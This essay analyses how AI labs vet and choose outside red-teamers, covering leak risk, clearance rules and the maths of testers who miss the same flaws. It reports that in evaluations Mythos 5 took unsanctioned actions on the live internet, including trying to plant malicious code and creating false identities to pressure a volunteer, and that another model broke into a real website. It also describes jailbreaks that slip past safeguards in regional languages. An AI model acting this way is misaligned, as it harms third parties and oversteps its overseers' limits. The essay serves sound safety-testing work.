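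The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview reported in April 2026 seems to have involved both an insider and a weakness in how the model was secured. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed source, reports that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly guessed where to find the model, with help from an earlier leak at another company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group said it acted out of curiosity.

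Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and it had no evidence that the intrusion had gone further. If the reports are right, closer vetting of the contractor's staff might have helped a little, though few background checks would identify someone who is merely too curious. Restricting the model to named, approved accounts would have made it harder to reach by guesswork. Approving an organisation also doesn't mean vetting everyone who works there. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, said that a leak "was bound to happen" and that thousands of people probably had access through the companies Anthropic had approved.

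In the summer of 2026, several models went beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests run by outside evaluators. The British government's AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

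The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately. The staff had already passed government checks, and vetting them again would not have changed any of this.

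A second incident involved Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had meant to keep its exercise offline, but a faulty configuration left the model with internet access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model broke into. Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in a misconfigured third-party environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these and the British case to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, one of which was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these accounts attributes an incident to an untrustworthy tester.

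Employees and people with clearances have done deliberate harm. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. He had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files, so a check at hiring would have found little. An alarm on large uploads might have caught him sooner.

Jack Teixeira of the Massachusetts Air National Guard held a top-secret clearance when he posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Local police had earlier refused him a firearms licence over remarks he made at school, so a more cautious investigator might have denied him the clearance. The Air Force's inspector general also found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he had no need for and had not fully reported it. His case supports both stricter vetting and closer supervision of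 people who have been cleared.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, passed two polygraph (lie detector) tests while he was spying. A polygraph records signs such as pulse and sweating as a person answers questions. Failures like this are probably hard to avoid, given the arithmetic of searching for spies, though Ames's results could have been a fluke.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

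In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined an agency that gives a fairly accurate polygraph test to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The council worked out what happens when the agency uses a sensitive setting, which fails more employees, and a lenient one, which fails fewer.

| Result | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
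| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive setting, the agency catches most of the spies, but only eight of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, about one in 200. With the lenient setting, nearly all the innocent employees pass, but so do eight spies. About one in 20 of the 41 people who fail is a spy.

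The cause is the low base rate, meaning the small share of spies among the people tested. If that share is *p*, the test catches a fraction *s* of the spies and wrongly fails a fraction *f* of everyone else, then the chance that a person who fails is really a spy is

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the sensitive setting, *p* is 0.001, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.16, so the result is 0.5 per cent. If one employee in 100 were a spy, the result for the same test would be nearly 5 per cent.

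The same calculation applies to the imaginary lab with 300 applicants. If one applicant in 1,000 is a thief, a rate chosen only to match the council's example, the lab can expect 0.3 thieves among the 300. A check as accurate as the sensitive polygraph would reject about 48 honest people and have roughly a one in four chance of removing a thief. Nobody has published the true share of thieves among would-be testers, and it could be far higher than one in 1,000 if foreign governments are actively trying to place people in the programme.

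Some forms of vetting are less vague than a polygraph. If a background check shows that an applicant invented a degree or hid a job with a rival, *f* is small because few honest people will share that result. The arithmetic is worst for weak signals that many honest people share, such as debts, relatives abroad or a nervous interview. It also matters who the 48 are, because a check that flags foreign relatives will mostly reject people with experience of other countries, and the lab will lose the differences in viewpoint that it went outside to find. If the check rejected people at random, the lab could replace them with similar applicants from the rest of the pool.

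When an applicant fails a check, the lab can investigate further or offer less sensitive access instead of rejecting them. This keeps honest applicants from being excluded, but it takes time, and labs rarely allow much time for testing.

### Who has trouble getting a clearance

The United States grants security clearances only to citizens, though an agency can in rare cases give a non-citizen limited access to some secret material. This rule alone excludes many of the people who know most about AI. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from China will since have become citizens, but a nationality rule can still affect much of the field. Britain also considers residence. It normally expects five years in the country for its middle level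 of clearance and ten for the highest, so that investigators have a history to check.

A government can also impose a nationality rule directly on a lab. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

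The government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow. A nationality rule is poorly suited to that kind of flaw because an American can use a jailbreak as easily as anyone else, though the rule may still keep the model from some hostile governments. In a letter reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), more than 100 security specialists asked for the rule to be withdrawn, arguing that other models could do similar work and that the rule deprived defenders of a good tool. The department agreed to lift the restrictions after less than three weeks, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

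As worded, the order covered the staff of UK AISI, most of whom are not Americans. The institute was testing Mythos 5 again by late July, when it found the model misbehaving on the live internet. A longer ban could have prevented that discovery, although it would also have prevented the misbehaviour.

Citizens with foreign ties can apply for an American clearance, but officials must consider whether a relative, a business interest or a second passport could expose them to pressure. The concern is reasonable, since some governments threaten the families of people who live abroad. But the scrutiny falls most heavily on recent immigrants and their children, who are often the people a lab needs to test a model in Farsi or Mandarin. Applicants with no close contacts outside the United States will find the questions easier to answer, but they may know less about how people in other countries would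 misuse the model.

Race is not an official criterion, but some of the criteria could affect racial groups differently. Debt is a common reason for refusal, because a person short of money may be easier to bribe. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median white household had about six times the wealth of the median Black household. A rule about unpaid debts may therefore exclude more Black applicants even if every official applies it fairly. This is an inference from the rules, and measuring any such effect would require refusal rates by race for applicants with similar records.

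Other evidence points more directly to suspicion based on ancestry. Andy Kim, now a US senator, has said that when he was a diplomat, the State Department barred him from working on Korean matters, although he held a top-secret clearance and had not asked to work on Korea. He believed the reason was his Korean surname. Other Asian American diplomats made similar complaints. Such restrictions kept officials from using their distinctive knowledge even after they had been cleared. In 2023 the department stopped attaching them to new clearances.

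The guidelines also count past drug use and unauthorised entry into computer systems against an applicant. Neither is an automatic bar, but both can discourage people in the hacker community, where some of the most inventive jailbreakers learn their skills, from applying. Clearance therefore narrows the pool more than the number of official refusals suggests, since that number leaves out everyone who lacked a passport or a sponsor, or who didn't expect to pass.

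Vetting also excludes people because it takes so long. A typical top-secret case took around eight months in late 2024, according to figures from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. A temporary clearance can shorten the wait, but is unlikely to cut it to the few days or weeks that labs allow for testing, so a lab that needs cleared testers has to use people who already hold a clearance. Most of them will have worked for the government, the armed forces or a defence contractor.

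### What vetting makes possible

A list of leaks can't show how many others vetting prevented, because a would-be thief who gives up on seeing the identity form leaves no trace. The National Research Council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening staff, but said it might deter some wrongdoers and draw confessions from others. An identity check may deter people in the same way, because someone who has shown a passport knows that the lab could identify them as a suspect after a leak. There is little firm evidence on how strong this effect is.

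The clearer benefit of vetting is that it gives testers more access. AISI can switch off a developer's filters because it is a "trusted testing partner", and NNSA staff could use classified knowledge in their tests of Claude. A lab is unlikely to let an anonymous volunteer do either. Without some way of establishing trust, many outside testers would be limited to the public version of a model. Hurel and colleagues suggest that access should depend partly on a tester's clearance or on the scope of the work.

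Such trust also makes mistakes more harmful. UK AISI's filters were off because the institute had earned the right to turn them off, and a model with its filters on might have stopped earlier. In response, the institute has tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. These measures protect against an honest tester's errors and would also make a dishonest tester easier to notice.

Vetting can become stricter as testers get more access. A Brazilian nurse using a chat window with the ordinary safeguards on can do little damage beyond passing on a jailbreak, so an identity check and a contract may be enough if her different questions are worth the added risk of a leak. A tester who works without safeguards needs closer checks and a system that records what they do. Anyone who can copy the weights could cause a loss that no court can reverse, so a long investigation and secure rooms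 that make copying difficult are easier to justify.

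## When a different tester is worth the added leak risk

A lab deciding whether a newcomer such as the Brazilian nurse is worth the added leak risk has to estimate how many flaws she would find that the other testers would miss. Her individual success rate is a poor guide, because the others may already have reported everything she finds. The mathematics for this estimate comes from software reliability, where researchers in the 1980s wanted to know how often separate teams make the same mistake.

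### Why similar testers miss the same flaws

Builders of safety-critical software sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and take a majority vote on the output. If each version failed on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, any two would fail together on one input in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that joint failures are more common than this whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams never speak to each other. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of a flight-control program, for which landing in turbulent wind is harder than flying level in calm air. If one version fails, the input was probably hard, so a second version is more likely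 to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the search for faults in a single program, which is close to what red-teamers do. Call a flaw *x*. A tester of type A misses it with probability *a*(*x*), and a tester of type B misses it with probability *b*(*x*). If they work separately, the chance that both miss this particular flaw is *a*(*x*) times *b*(*x*). Averaging over all the flaws gives the chance that both miss a flaw picked at random:

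E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*).

E is the average over flaws, so E[*a*] is the share of flaws that A misses. The covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), is positive if the flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. The covariance must be zero for the product of the two miss rates to equal the share of flaws that both testers miss.

For two testers of the same type, *b* equals *a*, and the formula becomes

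E[*a*²] = E[*a*]² + Var(*a*).

The variance, Var(*a*), measures how much the difficulty differs from flaw to flaw. It is zero if every flaw is equally hard for that type of tester and positive otherwise, so two testers of one type will almost always do worse on average than independence suggests. Eckhardt and Lee's proof applies to a pair drawn at random from a population, and two particular virologists might still complement each other well.

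*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Such teams fail together less often. In theory, they can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent, if the covariance between their failures is negative.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Littlewood and colleagues used data on computer science students who had looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven of the students read the code, and 36 ran the program to see whether it behaved correctly. Of the students who ran the program, 94% missed one particular fault, compared with 15% of those who read the code. For another fault, the figures were 19% and 78%.

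On average, a reader missed 43% of the faults and a runner 48%. By the paper's calculation from the miss rates for each fault, two readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults, two runners 30.6%, and a reader and a runner 18.9%. A reader was therefore better paired with a runner than with another reader, even though runners missed more faults on their own. In one of the two programs the covariance was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still did best. The experiment shows that researchers can measure this effect in people, although students looking for planted faults in a small program are very different from experts attacking a language model.

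### Choosing a second tester

Suppose that half of a model's flaws are technical, such as a way to extract attack code, and half are cultural, such as a failure to recognise scam messages in Nigerian Pidgin. A lab has already engaged one vetted specialist and has room for one more tester. It can take a second specialist or a newcomer with a different background and lighter vetting. The numbers here are invented:

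| Tester | Misses a technical flaw | Misses a cultural flaw | Misses overall | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Newcomer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

Two specialists both miss ½(0.2 × 0.2) + ½(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.34 of the flaws. A specialist and a newcomer both miss ½(0.2 × 0.9) + ½(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.21. A lab that ranked applicants by their individual scores would choose the second specialist and miss 13 more flaws in every hundred. Multiplying the testers' overall miss rates would also mislead the lab, giving 0.25 for the two specialists and 0.30 for the mixed pair. This calculation omits the variance in the specialists' miss rates, which adds 0.09 to their figure, and the negative covariance between the specialist's and newcomer's miss rates, which lowers theirs by 0.09.

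The newcomer is also more likely to leak, by 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.008. Let *V* be the value of finding a flaw before release, and *L* the harm from a leak. For a model with a single flaw, the newcomer is the better choice if 0.13*V* is greater than 0.008*L*. Since 0.13 / 0.008 is about 16, the lab should choose the newcomer unless the harm from a leak would be more than about 16 times the value of finding the flaw.

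Most models have more than one flaw. If this one has 20 of equal importance, the newcomer will add 2.6 discoveries on average, and the threshold rises to 325 times the value of finding a single flaw. A security team that compares the harm from a leak with the value of one typical discovery will therefore be too cautious.

If all the flaws are technical, however, two specialists both miss only 4% of them, against 18% for the mixed pair, so a second specialist finds more than the newcomer and is also less likely to leak. The newcomer's advantage disappears when about 74% of the flaws are technical. The covariance is still negative at that point, so opposite strengths don't guarantee that a mixed pair will find more. Littlewood and colleagues found the same in the railway data. When they recalculated for a program with more of the faults that runners were good at finding, two runners missed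 slightly less than a mixed pair (19.2% against 19.4%).

The choice between a specialist and a newcomer depends on the mix of flaws that remain when outside testing begins. If a lab's own staff have the same strengths as the specialists, they will already have found most of the technical flaws. Suppose a model's flaws are 80% technical and 20% cultural at first. One internal tester with the specialist's miss rates would leave a fifth of the technical flaws and four-fifths of the cultural ones, so the remaining flaws would be half technical and half cultural. The specialist would have been the better choice for the original model, but the newcomer is better after the internal test, as long as a leak wouldn't do too much harm.

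### Larger teams

The same numbers give these results for teams of up to four:

| Team | Flaws that everyone misses | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 50% | 0.2% |
| Two specialists | 34% | 0.4% |
| One specialist, one newcomer | 21% | 1.2% |
| Three specialists | 26% | 0.6% |
| Two specialists, one newcomer | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| One specialist, two newcomers | 11.7% | 2.2% |
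| Four specialists | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| Two specialists, two newcomers | 4.5% | 2.4% |

The best tester to add depends on who is already on the team. A lab should start with a specialist and, if a leak wouldn't do too much harm, add a newcomer. The third place should go to another specialist, who would improve the team slightly more than a second newcomer and be less likely to leak. Littlewood and colleagues prove more generally that if no method of searching is better than the others, alone or in combination, it is best to use them all as evenly as possible. With five searches and three methods, for instance, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

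Four specialists do about as well as one specialist and one newcomer, with a lower chance of a leak. A lab with plenty of trusted specialists could therefore make up for some of their sameness by using more of them, though it would pay for twice as many testers. This works only if additional specialists keep finding more cultural flaws, which they may not.

The risk of a leak also grows with the size of the team. If each tester leaks with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* testers is

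1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The chance of a leak is about 10% with 50 specialists and about 39% with 50 newcomers. With 45 specialists and five newcomers, it is 13%. The first few newcomers therefore add only a little to the total risk and are likely to find the most. Later ones add nearly as much risk but mostly repeat what earlier newcomers have found. Bug bounties show similar diminishing returns.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

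A lab does not know these probabilities in advance. It can estimate miss rates by planting known flaws in a model, as the railway experiment did, and counting how many each kind of tester finds. Leak rates are much harder to estimate because leaks are rare. If 100 newcomers test models and none of them leaks, the lab has learned little, since a group with a true leak rate of 0.01 would produce no leaks 37% of the time. Yet the decision depends heavily on the leak rate. If the newcomer's true rate is 0.03, the threshold for a single flaw falls from 16 to below 5, and if it is 0.004, the threshold rises to 65.

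Software engineers have had similar trouble quantifying the benefit of diversity. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that using several different versions of a program makes a system more reliable, but no agreement on how much more reliable. The formula is more useful for finding which guesses matter most than for producing an exact answer.

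Specialists can also overlook the same flaws as one another, which an average miss rate doesn't show. In the example, specialists miss 80% of cultural flaws. If each specialist has an independent one-in-five chance of noticing any given cultural flaw, 50 specialists would find practically all of them. If every specialist notices the same fifth, 50 specialists would still miss 80%. The calculations above assume that the chances are independent. If specialists all notice the same fifth instead, two specialists together miss 42% of all flaws rather than 34%, while the mixed pair's figure stays at 21%, and the threshold rises from 16 to 26.

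When Littlewood and colleagues replaced the miss rate for each fault with the average for its class, the estimated miss rate for two code readers fell from 24.4% to 20.7%, while the estimate for the mixed pair hardly changed. Broad categories such as "technical" and "cultural" therefore tend to make a team of similar people look better than it is.

Some flaws do far more harm than others, so a lab could weight flaws by the harm they would do, much as Littlewood and colleagues weight each fault by the share of failures it causes. Choosing the newcomer means missing 40 fewer of every hundred cultural flaws but 14 more of every hundred technical ones. Leaving leaks aside, the newcomer is therefore the better choice only if a technical flaw does less than about three times as much harm as a cultural one. A lab that worries mainly about help with weapons might well put the ratio higher than that.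 But a cultural flaw can also do great harm, for example if a model gives dangerous advice about overdoses to everyone who asks in Portuguese.

The figures for 50 testers apply only if testers leak independently, but they may leak together, as the artists with early access to Sora did over a shared grievance. If leaks cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula suggests for the same individual rates. In the extreme case where either all 50 newcomers leak or none do, the chance is 1% instead of 39%. However, a cluster may do more damage if the testers know different secrets.

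A security weakness in a system that all testers use, such as a badly secured login page, shouldn't count against the newcomer, because it exposes the lab just as much when a specialist logs in.

This kind of calculation is hardest to apply to catastrophic losses. The harm from a leaked jailbreak might be a few times the value of finding a flaw, but the harm from leaked model weights could be thousands of times that value, and then even a tiny difference in leak rates outweighs the gain from a different tester. Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible losses, so a lab might prefer to cap the total risk. Because each newcomer adds as much risk as five specialists, a 5% cap would allow 25 specialists, five newcomers, or 15 specialists and two newcomers.

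However, limiting access can offset a higher leak rate. The newcomer in the example is five times as likely to leak as a specialist, but if the lab limits her access so that a leak would do a fifth as much damage, the expected loss is the same for both. She might miss more with less access, so the lab would have to re-estimate her miss rates for the version she sees.

Training can change the miss rates too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. A lab could face a similar trade-off if it teaches newcomers its own methods. The newcomers would miss fewer technical flaws but might start to overlook the cultural ones they used to notice.

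### The "diversity trumps ability" theorem

Hong and Page (2004) made a better-known and stronger claim for mixed groups. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they argued that a group picked at random can do better than a group of the best individuals, which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". A brief to the US Supreme Court used the result to support diversity in the armed forces, according to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019). If the result held generally, a lab could pick its red-teamers by lottery from all reasonably able applicants.

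Hong and Page began with a simulation in which simple computer agents searched a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, for the highest value. Each agent had three different numbers between 1 and 12. It checked the points that many steps ahead and moved whenever it found a higher value. When it got stuck, the next agent continued from the same point, and the group stopped when no member could find an improvement. Over 50 trials, the ten agents with the best individual scores averaged 92.6, while ten randomly chosen agents averaged 94.5. The best agents had similar numbers, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

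In this simulation, agents picked at random were almost as able as the best ones. In a typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. Applicants to test an AI model are likely to differ much more in ability.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes the following:

- No agent ever makes a solution worse.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
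- For every solution except the best, at least one agent can improve on it.
- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a random group does better than a group of top scorers with probability one. In the proof, agents are drawn repeatedly from a fixed set of types. A large enough random group will include every type, so it will always reach the best solution. The top scorers from a much larger draw will all be copies of the single best agent, which sometimes fails to reach that solution.

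The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), found that the theorem is false as stated because it omits a necessary condition, that no two solutions have the same value. She considered the corrected version trivial, since it shows only that all the agents together do better than many copies of one. In her example with six types of agent, the theorem compares 50 agents drawn at random from the six types with the best 50 out of 10,000 draws from the same types. A lab choosing twelve people from 300 applicants can't select multiple copies of one person, so the theorem doesn't apply to its choice.

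Thompson also objected to the simulation. She thought the random group succeeded because of its randomness, which often improves search methods. To check, she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than a typical random group.

Grim and colleagues replied to this objection with new simulations. When they repeated the original experiment, the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They then built non-random groups whose members covered as many different step numbers as possible. These groups did significantly better than random ones, so randomness could not be the explanation. Thompson's diverse groups had done badly because Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares numbers position by position. It treats an agent with the numbers 1, 2, 3 as completely different from one with 3, 1, 2, although both look the same distances ahead.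 A lab that merely counts its testers' countries could make the same mistake of treating similar testers as different.

The same paper rejects the popular conclusion that diverse groups beat experts. When the values around the circle are random, an agent that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, so the "best" agents are just lucky. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another. Once those values were similar enough, groups of the best agents did slightly better than random groups. Random groups did better again when agents could draw on a much wider range of step numbers. Making groups smaller shifted the advantage towards the best agents.

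Parts of this loosely resemble red-teaming. Labs often use small teams, and skill at jailbreaking probably carries over from one model to the next. Both are reasons to prefer proven specialists. But people can misuse a language model in so many ways that a few similar specialists will try only some of them.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, goes further than Thompson and proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from assumptions that include no clones. Since both theorems can be proved, the result seems to depend on the assumptions. Hong and Page assume that everyone agrees on which solutions are better. This assumption fits red-teaming especially badly, since a lab may want outsiders partly because they judge harm differently from its staff.

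*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeats Hong and Page's work and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that their models give no reliable evidence of when. Experiments on people may be a better guide. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on hard mathematical or technical problems. This fits the two-tester example, in which the second specialist was the better choice once all the flaws were technical.

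Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases but defends a useful idea in it, "baton-passing", where one person gets stuck and another, who thinks differently, carries on from there. The joint-miss formula leaves this out because it assumes that testers work separately. Suppose the Brazilian nurse notices that the model gives careless answers when callers use a certain slang, and reports it as a problem with medical advice. A security specialist who reads her report might realise that the same slang gets past the safeguards on weapons, a flaw that neither of them would have found alone.

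A lab gets this benefit only if its testers can see each other's findings, which gives each of them more to leak. The testers also have to work well together. Hong and Page warn that groups of people with different identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust. Their model leaves out these problems.

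## What AI tests show about different kinds of tester

To apply the joint-miss formula, a lab needs to know which flaws each kind of tester misses, but studies of AI testing seldom measure this. Some count the flaws that testers found. In others, people rate answers that someone else obtained from a model. Still others report little more than the number of participants. Ratings matter because a tester has to recognise a harmful answer before reporting it, but ratings don't show who would have obtained that answer.

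### Public red-teaming exercises

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran with government partners in late 2024. All three tested production models, so the organisers could admit strangers without risking leaks about an unreleased model.

The first exercise was a pilot for ARIA, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme for assessing AI risks. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make three language models fail in everyday roles, such as by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice or a television guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. These testers split into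 two teams and attacked office software from four developers.

Kennedy and colleagues say the second group still came from a wide range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. If so, a lab could select for skill by giving every applicant a trial on a released model, without going back to people it already knows. A trial would also measure skill more directly than the written answers that Anthropic scored for its Constitutional Classifiers programme. But the paper doesn't report how many flaws were found or compare the volunteers with any other group, so it is evidence only about recruitment.

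The third exercise, in Singapore, produced separate figures for experts and for a wider pool. IMDA, the government body that organised it, published them in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). IMDA brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and 308 people later took part online. Both groups looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four models, including Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1. Trained annotators then decided which submitted answers were biased.

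| | Experts in person | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54, from nine countries | 308, from seven countries |
| Time | Half a day | Any time over 12 days |
| Answers submitted | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Answers accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Accepted answers per person | 25 | 6 |

The annotators accepted almost the same share of answers from each group, so an online participant's answer was about as likely to be sound as an expert's. The experts averaged about four times as many accepted answers per person as the online participants. But the experts were at an organised event, while online participants could log in for a few minutes and never return, so the gap may reflect effort as much as skill. The totals also don't show how many separate flaws each group found, because many people can expose the same stereotype.

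Language made a clearer difference. Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English prompts for 30.6%. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' fluency partly explains this, and the figures don't show how often prompts in each language succeeded. Still, a tester who reads no Thai could not have contributed to the Thai results.

The experts also influenced what everyone looked for. In workshops before the event, they named the kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own countries. India's priorities included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance. Neither was among the exercise's nine general categories. A lab could easily leave out both if its own staff drew up the list of risks.

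In another Singapore challenge in 2026, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). One tester needed over an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but the same app released its data immediately in Khmer. The organisers chose this single example, and it doesn't show how common such gaps are. Darshini Ramiah of IMDA claims more broadly in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards which look robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages or in regional slang.

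### Whether people find more flaws that concern their own group

In South Korea, students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area often face the assumption that they are less able. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 of them to look for this prejudice in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. After 20 minutes of training, the testers spent up to 45 minutes on the task and made 82 attempts to elicit it. They judged 52 successful, 14 unclear and 16 unsuccessful. Many used their own experience. For example, a private tutor drew on what colleagues had said about parents who want tutors only from prestigious universities.

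The study shows that people new to red-teaming can find bias against their own group. It doesn't show that they find more than others would, since the testers scored their own attempts and there was no comparison group of outsiders. Most testers struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, and 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. A lab that gives newcomers a brief trial might therefore mistake a slow start for a lack of ability.

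Participants' distress also rose sharply during the session, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them. They had already turned away seven applicants who showed possible symptoms of trauma. This precaution was sensible, but like other kinds of screening, it may exclude some of the people who know most about the harm.

An earlier experiment did include outsiders. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 225 red-teamers in the United States, who held 8,360 conversations in English with an undisclosed model. Each tester's instructions combined a rule to break with other details, such as a topic or a kind of use. In tests for hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group were supposed to make half of these attempts, and other people the rest.

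Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, and non-members in 29%. Members got it to break any rule, assigned or not, in 41% of attempts, and non-members in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so matching testers to the group had no clear effect on how often they succeeded.

This result is only limited evidence against using varied testers. The instructions told everyone what to look for, and a tester's background may matter most when the tester has to think of the harm unaided. Weidinger and colleagues also measured only how often each group succeeded, not whether the two groups found the same flaws.

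### Whether people judge the same answer differently

Matching had a clearer effect on ratings. Weidinger and colleagues asked members and non-members of the target groups whether the model had broken the rule. Members said it had in 45% of cases, and non-members in about 39%. These figures are from the paper's tables, but its text gives 30% for non-members. The gap was significant for hate speech (50% against about 40%) but not for stereotypes. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which a tester from outside the group might not think worth reporting.

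People outside a group sometimes judge content about it more strictly than members do. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 social media posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and overall non-members more often called a post toxic. For posts about Asians, however, non-members more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. The study used short posts generated by a language model, while *STAR* used long conversations with a chatbot, so the two results don't contradict each other. A lab that relies on non-members to judge harm to a group may get false alarms as well as missed harms.

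Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues' *DICES Dataset* (2023) compared ordinary raters with Google's safety experts. In the study, 104 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of them. The experts were much stricter, calling 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority thought them safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A majority vote of this larger, more varied group would therefore have been a poor substitute for the experts.

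A successor to this work, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), used images instead of text. The researchers recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 generated images. Raters trained in safety policy missed many cases of bias that the larger group considered harmful, though they did better on violent and sexual images. The researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters, so the specialists would probably miss less in an ordinary sample. The researchers also did not know the specialists' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether the gap came from training or life experience.

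### How unevenly skill is spread

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early study of crowd testers. In it, 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from the company's models. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some testers were much more effective than others, though all had the same task. The testers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. When other people reviewed a sample, they often disagreed about which had worked.

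A crowd of hundreds can therefore have only a few dozen active testers. It may also be less varied than its size suggests. Of the 115 people who answered a survey about themselves, 82% were white and most had a degree. The researchers could not test whether background affected success, because they had collected the data anonymously. Paying by the task also encouraged some workers to submit many small variations on one idea.

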